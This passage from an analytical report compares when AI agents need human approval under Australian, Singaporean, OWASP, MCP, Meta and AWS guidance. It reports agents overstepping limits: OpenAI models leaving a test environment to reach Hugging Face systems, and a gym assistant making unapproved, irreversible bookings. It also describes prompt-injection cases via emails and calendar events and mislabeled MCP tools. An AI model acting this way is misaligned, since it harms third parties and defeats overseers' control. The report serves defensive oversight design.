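Requiring approval would therefore not have stopped the break-in, but it might well have prevented the loss. A request to approve an unfamiliar payment is a kind of alert, which the organisation in the scenario lacked.

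How much the manager could have prevented depends on which actions the rule required them to approve. If it covered only payments, the attacker could first change the price or bank details in the contract, and a manager who compared the payment with the contract would see no discrepancy. If it covered only large payments, the attacker could make a series of small ones. Under either rule, the attacker could still use the agent's access to read confidential contracts, and could send them out without approval unless the organisation also required it for network egress.

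The financial system itself has to refuse any payment that lacks a manager's approval, whoever appears to be requesting it. If an attacker used carefully worded requests to get the agent to attempt a payment, a check in the agent's own software could hold the payment for approval. But an attacker who obtained the agent's credentials could use them on the financial system directly, and that check would never run.

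In another scenario, an agent that handles customer support tickets relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. A person's standing authorisation has the same weakness, because it reflects their judgement of the system on the day they granted it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expiry dates for delegations between agents, which would be sensible for standing authorisations too.

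### Low-risk tasks and high-cost actions

The guidance appears to contradict itself. The six agencies advise organisations in their introduction to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would have ruled out deploying the procurement agent at all. Yet they also include approval rules for high-stakes actions and special credentials for high-impact ones, and they open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

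The conflict is smaller if one separates the task from the actions an agent could take while doing it. Tidying a shared drive is a low-risk task, but an agent with permission to delete files could destroy the only copy of a contract. The design part of the guidance supports this reading by recommending controls so that an agent approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". One such control is an approval checkpoint that the agent must pass before going beyond its assigned work.

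The advice can also be read as describing the first stage of deployment. The guidance recommends phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually expands an agent's access and independence and withdraws them after failures. Its conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which is milder than the introduction's "only". When it announced the document, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations both to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks. The NCSC's own advice that month was to "start small", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

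This may be partly because the document has several audiences. An organisation that buys an agent can restrict it to low-risk work, but the developer can't count on every customer doing so and has to provide approval checkpoints for those who don't.

The distinction between tasks and actions is the most convincing of these explanations for an organisation deploying agents today, because it lets the word "only" keep its literal meaning. It also suggests a practical test based on how often an agent reaches the checkpoint for actions with a high cost of error. Reaching it once a year means the checkpoint is working as a safeguard, but if the agent reaches it every morning, the task was probably never low-risk, and the organisation should reconsider whether to give it to an agent.

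### The Australian notices of July and August 2026

Two incidents led the directorate to restate its advice, with some changes. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a test in which OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. The models were searching for the solution to their assigned benchmark. In its response, the directorate recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" and clear approval points for higher-risk activities.

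In the May guidance, sensitivity was a reason not to use an agent for a task, but under the July notice an agent might take a sensitive action with approval. The notice also recommends starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". This supports reading the low-risk limit as a first stage, at least for organisations.

The May trigger would have applied to this incident, since a connection from a closed test environment to the internet is clearly network egress, but approval would have been a weak defence. The models got out partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and a checkpoint can hold only the traffic that passes through it. The directorate also stresses that OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is limited evidence about agents in ordinary use.

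In the second, more everyday case, ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice extending its advice to individuals. It advised them to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and have a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly where these may involve third-party services or other users.

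Booking a gym class is about as low-risk as a task can be, so the case shows why limiting agents to low-risk tasks cannot replace a rule about actions. The May guidance also does not specify whose losses count towards the cost of an error. Here the user got the classes and the other customer bore the loss, so a user who considered only their own losses would have seen no reason to require approval. The August wording addresses this by drawing attention to actions that affect other people, which is closer to an external trigger than to one based on the cost of error.

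Even then, the approval request would have had to describe the change to the other customer's place. If the assistant had asked only whether to book Tuesday's class, the user would probably have agreed without learning about the waiting list.

### Intervention in the Digital Transformation Agency's addendum

Australian government bodies have a separate standard for their own agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* offers best practice that these bodies are "expected to apply" (a later section examines how binding that phrase is). Criterion AGT.1.2, on human oversight, appears under the heading "Agencies must" and includes "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions".

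The trigger is broad, since either irreversibility or high risk is enough. The requirement is weaker than in the joint guidance, because a process that only enables intervention may still let the action go ahead if nobody steps in. The criterion expressly allows a human-on-the-loop model as well as a human-in-the-loop one, and the addendum's introduction gives the on-the-loop model as its example of human oversight. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addendum on 4 June, it likewise described staff who monitor agents in real time, adjust their actions and pause or stop them.

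When an office agent tries to make a $20,000 payment while its supervising clerk is at lunch, a prior approval requirement holds the payment until the clerk returns, whereas a mere power to intervene lets it go through in the clerk's absence.

The cost model gives a rough estimate that, with $5,000 at stake, the attentive clerk's prior approval saved $30 per payment on average. If the same clerk only watches, and looks at one payment in ten before it is complete, the average saving falls to $3. Watching also takes less of the clerk's time, so it may be the better choice for small or correctable payments. It is a poor fit for irreversible actions, which are the ones the criterion names, because the clerk cannot intervene once the action is complete. The joint guidance also warns that agents can outpace human monitoring.

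A government body could narrow the gap by adding a delay, for example by holding each large payment for an hour so that someone has time to cancel it. It could also adopt prior approval, which AGT.1.2 permits. The criterion also includes human review "at key stages", but the organisation chooses the stages.

Two of the addendum's design criteria, AGT.3.5 and AGT.3.6, address approval more directly. Both are recommendations, listed under "Agencies should". In AGT.3.5, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends "maintaining approvals for agent use of high-impact tools". Tying approval to the tool makes the rule easy to enforce but coarse, because an agent might use the same database tool to look up an address and to delete a thousand records. The wording would also allow a single approval to connect the tool, after which the agent could use it freely. AGT.3.6 adds that safeguards should be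 part of the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals.

The two documents treat deletion differently. Under the joint guidance, a request to delete audit logs would wait until a person approved it. In the addendum's section on monitoring, the Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of an agent that is barred from deleting emails, audit logs or datasets, and recommends watching it closely to make sure it stays within its permissions. The ban is stricter than an approval requirement as long as it prevents deletion. If the agent is still technically able to delete the logs, monitoring may reveal the deletion only after they are gone.

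## Irreversible actions: Singapore's framework for agentic AI

In Singapore's framework, IMDA's first example of an irreversible action is permanent deletion, which the joint guidance allows only with approval and the Australian addendum bans. Under the framework, an organisation considers reversibility when it decides whether a job suits an agent, and again when it decides which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. IMDA's examples don't all fit one meaning of "irreversible", and the choice of meaning changes which actions need approval.

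### Reversibility as a risk factor and as a trigger

IMDA assesses the risk of giving an agent a task by how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the impact would be. Reversibility is one of five factors that affect impact. The others are how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can reach external systems, and how wide a range of actions it can take. IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

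If the organisation goes ahead, it should define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next action. IMDA suggests placing some of these checkpoints before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.

The risk factor applies to a whole job and the trigger to a single action, so they can conflict. A scheduling agent rates as low risk on the first, but every invitation it sends is a communication, so on a literal reading of the trigger it would need approval before sending each one. Meetings are also not always easy to move, since rescheduling doesn't refund a guest who has already bought a plane ticket.

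An organisation can sometimes avoid the trigger by redesigning the job. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, has agents draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth from documents such as tax submissions and property reports. According to IMDA's case study, the agents make no decisions, and human reviewers give the final approval. A wrong draft does little harm as long as the reviewer notices the mistake. The office agent could work the same way, drafting emails to suppliers for the clerk to send.

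### The other three triggers

IMDA lists irreversible actions alongside three other triggers.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | What the office agent might ask about |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions and decisions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, actions that may trigger liability | Accepting a supplier's new contract terms |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Paying an invoice |
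| Atypical behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Opening the payroll database |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a certain amount | Any payment above the clerk's chosen limit |

These are suggestions, and some would be redundant if an organisation applied all of them literally. If every payment needs approval because payments are irreversible, a user gains nothing by also asking to approve purchases above $500. IMDA's own scale of human involvement includes agents that can make payments up to a set amount without approval. The list therefore makes more sense as a set of options from which each organisation builds its own rule.

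The high-stakes trigger resembles the rules for consequential actions at OpenAI and Google. Its broadest part is "actions that may trigger liability", which could include almost any purchase or promise to a customer. It also covers some decisions that are easy to reverse in software. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. A recruiter could presumably restore a rejected candidate to the list in seconds, but the candidate might already have taken another job.

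The atypical behaviour trigger depends on what the agent usually does, so it can cover an action that would otherwise be harmless. If an agent that doesn't normally use the payroll database opens it without changing anything, its supervisor would probably still want to know why. This makes the trigger useful against an attacker who has taken control of the agent, unless the attacker only makes payments that look ordinary.

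The organisation also has to choose a sensible baseline. Suppose most of the office agent's payments are for $200 orders of paper and a few are for $20,000 machines. A rule modelled on the delivery example would flag everything above $400, including every machine. Comparing each payment with earlier ones to the same supplier would work better, except for new suppliers, which have no payment history.

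IMDA's reason for user-set limits is that people differ in how much risk they accept. It describes these limits as going beyond the organisation's own, which suggests that users may add approvals but not remove them. Some companies let users do both. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, for example, a user or organisation can choose more permissive settings for a low-risk project, such as a prototype with no access to live systems.

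### Three senses of "irreversible"

An action is technically irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. Other actions can be reversed, but only with money, time or someone else's cooperation. Some can be undone in the system but still have legal or social effects. A company can delete a signed contract from its files and still have to honour it. An email program may be able to recall a message, but the recipient may already have read it.

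IMDA uses all three senses of "irreversible" without separating them. Permanent deletion is technically irreversible. The risk factor is whether changes can be "easily reversed", which is a question of difficulty. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale, which are legal effects. Whether a deletion with a backup or a refundable payment counts as irreversible depends on the sense used.

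| Sense of "irreversible" | Deletion with a backup | Refundable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Technically impossible to undo | No, if the backup works and the agent cannot delete it too, but any work since the last backup is lost | No, if the recipient still has the money and returns it |
| Undone only at a cost | Yes, because staff must restore the data while others wait for it | Yes, but often only a few minutes' work and a short delay |
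| Legal or social effect remains | Seldom, though a deadline missed during the outage stays missed | Possibly, if the payment also accepted an offer or the supplier has already shipped the goods |

The two actions also differ in who controls the reversal. A company can restore its own backup, but it needs the recipient or a bank to return a payment. People who call a payment refundable usually assume that the recipient is honest. But approval is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and if the mistake was to pay a fraudster, the money may be gone. An organisation should therefore assume the action was a mistake when judging whether it can be reversed.

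The cost model used earlier can take account of all three senses. Let *L* be the loss if nobody reverses a wrong action, *k* the cost of trying to reverse it, *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *e* the loss that remains even after a successful reversal. The average loss from a wrong action is then

*k* + (1 − *s*) × *L* + *s* × *e*.

*s* is zero when an action is technically irreversible, *k* is high when reversing it is costly, and *e* is high when it has a lasting legal or social effect. The table applies these variables to three invented cases. As before, 1% of actions are wrong, the clerk notices 60% of the errors, and each review costs $2.

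| Action | *L* | *k* | *s* | *e* | Average loss per wrong action | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a customer database that has a backup | $50,000 | $600 | 98% | $0 | $1,600 | $9.60 |
| Making a refundable payment | $5,000 | $20 | 95% | $0 | $270 | $1.62 |
| Making a refundable payment that also accepts a contract | $5,000 | $20 | 95% | $2,000 | $2,170 | $13.02 |

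With these figures, the company should require approval for the deletion but not for the simple payment. A literal reading of IMDA's trigger for irreversible actions gives the opposite result, because a deletion with a backup isn't permanent and a refundable payment is still a payment. The high-stakes trigger might still require approval for the deletion if the database is sensitive. The third case shows that a legal effect can justify approval even when the money is easy to recover.

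The size of that legal effect may be hard to predict. The law hasn't settled how far an agent can bind a company when it acts on its own, according to *Supporting the Safe Adoption of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann on the first version of the framework. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in January that it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's error, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She added that consumer protection law applies however a company provides its service. A company whose agent sells something at the wrong price may therefore be unable to cancel the sale.

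Two more of IMDA's case studies show that the duration of an approval also matters. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The credential is a standing authorisation for payments that may be hard to recover, but it lasts only one payroll cycle. The ceiling can catch an inflated total, though it would not by itself reveal that the agent had swapped two employees' salaries.

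By default, Tencent's CodeBuddy keeps permission to edit files only until the session ends, but permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. If reversibility alone set the duration, permission to edit would last longer, because a programmer can often undo an edit from the file's version history, while a shell command can delete files permanently. CodeBuddy reduces the risk by asking for approval again when it detects a suspicious command, even one the user has already allowed.

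### Support tickets at Dayos

The automation company Dayos uses three tiers for its own IT support. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. IMDA's case study shows how severity and reversibility relate to the tiers.

| Share of tickets | Dayos's assessment | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent acts, and the employee who asked confirms or rejects its proposal |
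| 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to the links between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must sign off |
| 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releasing software, security changes, changes to permissions | The agent may not act |

Severity and reversibility determine how much harm a mistake would do, while the feasibility of oversight determines whether a reviewer could prevent it. When review is impractical, the company may as well let the agent take a minor action, but it has reason to keep the agent from taking a dangerous one. An engineer's approval is therefore most useful in the middle tier. The case study gives no formula for combining the three scores, so another company could not use it to reproduce the tiers.

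Dayos allows only people to carry out actions in its top tier, whereas under IMDA's trigger an agent could take an irreversible action with a person's approval. Dayos considers top-tier actions too risky for agents at the technology's current stage, but plans to reconsider the ban for specific actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in use.

Some tickets in Dayos's automated tier could lead to lasting harm, although Dayos argues that every action in the tier is reversible and that it can therefore correct mistakes "without any lasting damage". If an impostor gets a new password for an employee's account and reads the employee's email, an engineer can reset the password again in a minute but cannot undo the disclosure. The confirmation step would not prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

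An action also stays reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. If Dayos's fortnightly audit covered one automated ticket in ten, it would miss at least 90% of the mistakes that nobody had reported and find the rest about a week late on average. In the cost model, this delay lowers *s*, however easy the action is to reverse technically.

The boundary between tiers is also unclear in places. The agent handles access requests but is not allowed to modify permissions, even though granting access often means changing them. Dayos may treat routine access differently from changes to sensitive rights, but the agent would then have to tell them apart when it sorts tickets. Removing the agent's ability to make the forbidden changes would be safer, and IMDA generally prefers such technical limits to instructions.

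Dayos is looser than the irreversible trigger in one respect. Its agent answers status inquiries without an engineer's approval, even though IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible. This is sensible, because a wrong answer about a ticket usually does little harm. Reversibility works better as a trigger when an organisation also considers severity, as Dayos does.

Dayos is reporting on its own scheme and sells Hero, the platform on which the agent runs, so its case study is not independent evidence that the tiers prevent mistakes. IMDA invites organisations to submit their experiences as case studies. In a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026), Dayos promoted its inclusion as one of 14 industry case studies and described the framework as a government-issued standard for what counts as truly agentic, although IMDA writes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. A later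 note from the law firm Rajah & Tann, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, presents Dayos as an apt illustration of how to limit risk, but it relies on the same account and so is not independent evidence either.

### Changes between the versions

Teo announced version 1.0 at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June without changing the version number. The four triggers and their examples are almost word for word the same in the January text. The changes that matter most for approval are in the surrounding advice.

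| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5, as updated in June |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | High-stakes, irreversible, atypical, set by the user | The same four |
| Reversibility as a risk factor | Whether changes are easily reversed | Adds obligations such as a contract or sale |
| Other risk factors | Seven, including autonomy and the complexity of the task | Adds outside providers and the complexity of the whole system |
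| Approver unreachable, or no approval policy for a new action | No stated default | Deny the action by default |
| Limits set by the user | Listed as a trigger | Also recommended for users who deal with an organisation's agent, such as its customers |

The default denial may matter more than any change to the triggers would have, because no organisation can list every irreversible action in advance, especially for an agent that uses a computer as a person would. An organisation could follow version 1.0 and still let an unlisted action through, whereas under version 1.5 the agent has to wait until someone decides how to treat it.

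But denying an action by default can also have irreversible effects. If the supervising clerk is at lunch when a supplier's offer expires at one o'clock, the company may lose the offer for good. An organisation that adopts this default needs a second approver for urgent actions, or must accept that it will sometimes miss a deadline.

Version 1.5 still appeared to be the latest in early November 2026, although more changes may follow. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026), published on 7 October, reported that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. A week later IMDA announced a starter kit for testing agents, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the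 decisions it makes. It complements the framework, which already advises organisations to test whether an agent asks for human approval when it should. On 4 November another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

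## External and state-changing actions: triggers in technical standards

An agent's request rarely shows whether a payment is refundable or a deleted file has a backup. Engineers have therefore looked for triggers that software can check more easily: whether an action writes or only reads, whether it destroys something or only adds to it, and whether it reaches outside the system. These triggers are easy to apply and don't rely on the agent to recognise a consequential action. However, they only roughly indicate how much harm a mistake would do, and they depend on someone describing each tool truthfully.

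### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an application, such as a coding assistant, to "servers", programs that each offer the agent one or more tools. Its specification of 25 November 2025 recommends that there always be a human in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical specifications lets developers depart from a recommendation for a good reason, whereas "MUST" does not. The specification also leaves the design of any user interaction to the application. A draft of a later version keeps the same wording.

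This recommendation covers all tool use, so it contains no trigger. Like the Australian addendum's criterion on intervention, it is also looser than an approval requirement, because a cancel button would arguably satisfy it.

MCP servers can attach labels to their tools, which offer a basis for more selective approval. MCP added these labels in March 2025, and a later post explains their use (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Apart from a display name, there are four labels, each with a cautious default.

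| Label | Question | Answer assumed if the label is missing | What an application might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they destroy something rather than only add to it? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the agent safely repeat the same request? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
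| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check what comes back for malicious content |

A sample tool in Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for web developers, deletes a user's account. Its labels mark it as a destructive tool that changes data but is safe to repeat, since deleting the same account twice has no additional effect. Compare it with an invented tool, `find_invoice`, which searches the company's own files and carries a read-only label. An application that trusts both servers could apply three rules in order:

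1. If the tool is read-only, run it.
2. If it is destructive or open to the outside world, ask the user first.
3. Otherwise, follow the user's general approval setting.

The invoice search runs immediately, while the account deletion waits for a person who can see which account will be deleted. Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal-based coding agent, works similarly, according to Vaughan (2026) in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a personal blog post. A tool flagged for external access triggers a confirmation dialog, while a tool with neither that flag nor a destructive label follows the user's configured approval policy.

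The second rule needs both of its labels. A developer could accurately label a payment or email tool non-destructive, because it adds a transaction or message and deletes nothing. If the application asked for approval only before using destructive tools, the office agent could pay a fraudster without asking but would need approval to delete temporary files. None of the labels covers the amount of money involved or whether anyone can reverse the action. A deletion counts as destructive even if a backup makes it reversible, and an email counts as additive even though it is often impossible to take back.

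The first rule also has a gap. A tool that fetches web pages can be accurately labeled read-only, because fetching a page changes nothing. But an agent can put private data in the web address it requests, and whoever runs the site can then read it. An application meant to prevent leaks should therefore check whether a read-only tool contacts external systems before letting it run without confirmation.

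"Outside" can mean beyond the user's own computer or beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs, so two applications could treat the same shared company folder differently. The labels also apply to a tool as a whole, which works badly for a tool that runs any typed command. Such a tool needs the destructive label because it can delete files, so an application that follows the label will interrupt the user even when the agent only lists files.

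### Labels that an application cannot trust

A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. MCP therefore requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. As Vaughan notes, labels affect the approval dialog but don't restrict what the tool does. Restricting the tool requires other software, such as a sandbox.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The project chose to call every label a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it.

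A reasonable position between these two is for an application to accept labels that add a confirmation and ignore labels that remove one. Accepting the first kind is safe because a server's operator gains little by falsely labeling a tool as destructive. An unknown server's "read-only" label has no effect, and its tools keep the cautious defaults until the user or the company decides to trust the server. The disadvantage is that users get many confirmation requests for harmless tools, which contributes to approval fatigue.

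In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, many servers have no labels, applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults, and most applications trust any server the user has installed. A user who installs a malicious server therefore unknowingly accepts its labels too. A company that runs its own servers is in a much better position because it can check the labels against the code.

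The post also reports that no application shows the labels in its approval requests, and that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. It recommends using labels for the user interface and relying on network controls and similar software for firm guarantees.

### OWASP's advice on excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has included "excessive agency" in its ranked list of security risks for language-model applications since 2023. An application has this weakness if an unexpected output from the model can lead to a damaging action, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary mistake. OWASP traces the weakness to tools with unnecessary functions, excessive permissions or too much autonomy, and human approval addresses only the last of these.

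The 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM08*, was inconsistent about which actions needed approval. It described the flaw as a failure to verify and approve "high-impact actions", but its remedy was for a person to approve "all actions". The next edition, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, limited the remedy to high-impact actions. Neither entry defines "high-impact". A trigger based on state changes would also catch OWASP's examples, which are deleting a user's documents, publishing a social media post and sending an email.

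OWASP's attack scenario changed more between the 2023 and 2025 editions than its examples did. In both editions, a malicious email takes over an assistant that only needs to summarise the user's mail but can also send messages. In the 2023 edition the assistant sends spam, while in the 2025 edition it searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP's remedies stayed the same: use a tool that can only read mail, grant read-only permission, or have the user review and send every draft. The first two block this route of attack, whereas review works only if the user notices something wrong. OWASP also suggests limiting the rate at which the assistant can send emails, which would reduce spam much more than data theft, since a single email is enough to leak a password.

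In the 2025 entry, approval comes after five measures that restrict what the agent can do or reach. The entry also recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check each one against security policy, and it allows developers to put the approval step in those systems, where it was needed in the joint guidance's procurement scenario.

OWASP published the third version of its LLM Top 10 on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, reports that the remedies changed little and still include human approval of high-impact actions. Citadelo's own checklist gives more usable triggers for approval: sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions.

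For the first time, the ranking also drew on records of real incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 and could classify 6,639, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for the rest, and the two agreed closely on excessive agency. This is good evidence that agents with too much power cause harm in practice, but it doesn't show how much of that harm an approval step would have prevented.

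OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, compiled with more than 100 contributors. According to Invicti, the older list covers models used as components of an application, while the new one covers models that act. In summarizing the new list's recommendations, the security vendor Aikido mentions human approval for high-impact actions and for changes to an agent's goal, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber mentions authentication and approval of individual actions.

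Requiring human approval for a change of goal could stop an attack before the agent takes any harmful action, but software would have to detect the change, and a hijacked agent may present its new goal as a step towards the old one. People can also be misled. When OWASP (2025) announced the agentic list, it warned that confident, polished explanations had led human operators to approve harmful actions.

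Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks more approval steps are the wrong response to the 2026 list. In comments reported by ReversingLabs, he argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His objection is stronger against standing authorisations and fixed labels, which are set before anyone knows what the agent will do, than against a dialog that shows the actual payment the agent is about to make. Fast feedback, like any review after the fact, also does little about mistakes that can't be corrected.

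### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A tool that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with others. In a demonstration that the MCP project describes, researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar event. When an agent read the event through a calendar tool, the instructions could cause it to run code on the user's computer through another tool. Reading a calendar would not normally trigger approval, and a label on the calendar tool could not show which other tools the user had connected.

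Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule about such combinations. Meta based it partly on the "lethal trifecta" of Simon Willison, who also described the attack on Operator: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
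- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty working memory, the agent must not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The rule therefore doesn't always require human approval, and Meta is researching whether other AI agents could provide the validation.

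Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an inbox assistant that receives spam telling it to send the user's private mail to an attacker. The developer can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, although a friend's account may be compromised. Removing access to private data (B) makes the assistant nearly useless for this job. To restrict external communication (C), the developer can let the assistant send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

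To see how this rule differs from a list of actions, suppose both apply to the same agent and the company's list requires approval for every payment and email.

| What the office agent does in one session | Properties | List of actions | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises suppliers' invoices for the clerk | A, B | No approval | No supervision |
| Emails shops for paper prices, without access to company data | A, C | Approval for each email | No supervision |
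| Pays wages from the company's own verified payroll file | B, C | Approval for each payment | No supervision |
| Reads a supplier's emailed invoice and pays it | A, B, C | Approval for the payment | Supervision |

The payroll session involves no untrusted input, so an attacker has no obvious way to redirect the agent, and Meta's rule lets it proceed. The agent can still pay someone ten times their salary by mistake. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' own errors or excessive privileges. A company that adopted it in place of a list would therefore lose the protection against mistakes that OpenAI designed its confirmations to provide.

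The combination rule can give reviewers fewer requests to consider, because it doesn't require approval in sessions where an attack is unlikely. But it ignores the size of the loss, so in the invoice session it requires supervision for a $3 payment as well as a $20,000 one. A company could combine the two rules by requiring approval for large payments in every session and for all payments once the agent has read something from outside.

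That requires software to track what the agent has read. Meta allows an agent's properties to change during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session is supposed to remove the effect of earlier untrusted input, but this fails if the agent keeps notes between sessions. Invicti points out that a malicious instruction in stored memory can affect every later session that reads it.

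In Meta's other examples, the choice of safeguard depends partly on convenience. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private information, so it asks for confirmation before any action, such as paying a deposit. It also may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself, which prevents leaks through read-only tools. An internal coding agent, by contrast, can change live systems without asking, because Meta's developers want to minimize human intervention. Filters keep untrusted data away from it, and people review data the filters have wrongly blocked, so they approve what the agent may read rather than its actions.

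Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically". The claim is plausible when software removes a property completely, but it doesn't hold when C depends on a user's confirmation. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. All its examples are hypothetical, so they explain the rule without testing it.

### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) returns to severity and reversibility as triggers and uses software to enforce the resulting tiers. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises customers to sort agents' actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified. Explicit approval is required for any action that is high-risk, even if it is reversible, or irreversible, even if it is low-risk.

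| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Act freely | Get approval |
| **Medium risk** | Notify an operator | Get approval |
| **High risk** | Get approval | Get approval |

The notification tier puts a person on the loop only for actions the person can still correct. The top right cell is harder to defend, because if a sent message counts as irreversible, the cell's rule would delay even the routine status replies that Dayos lets its agent send.

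AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that its software checks at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Like IMDA and Google, it places the rule outside the model, which works as long as the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The software can enforce the tiers, but the customer still has to decide which actions are high-risk. AWS sells the products it recommends and gives no figures on how well the tiers work.

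An automated filter removes requests that break policy before a reviewer sees them. For the rest, AWS says the reviewer should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default would normally be not to pay, as under Singapore's default denial.

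AWS presents its coding tool Kiro as an example of the same approach, but the level of human review in Kiro depends on the mode, not the action. In supervised mode a person reviews every action, and in autopilot mode the agent has full autonomy.

### Formal standards bodies and work in progress

MCP is an open-source project, and the other advice comes from a non-profit foundation and two companies. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti names all nine, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a formal standards body, and its companion document on generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. The mapping helps a company fit excessive agency into an existing compliance programme, but it doesn't make OWASP's advice on high-impact actions a NIST requirement for approval. China's TC260 has addressed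 agents directly, in its July 2026 guidance and in two drafts it released for comment.

Some of the technical work is still at an early stage. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received a donated Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to runtime enforcement. The announcement doesn't specify which actions would need human approval.

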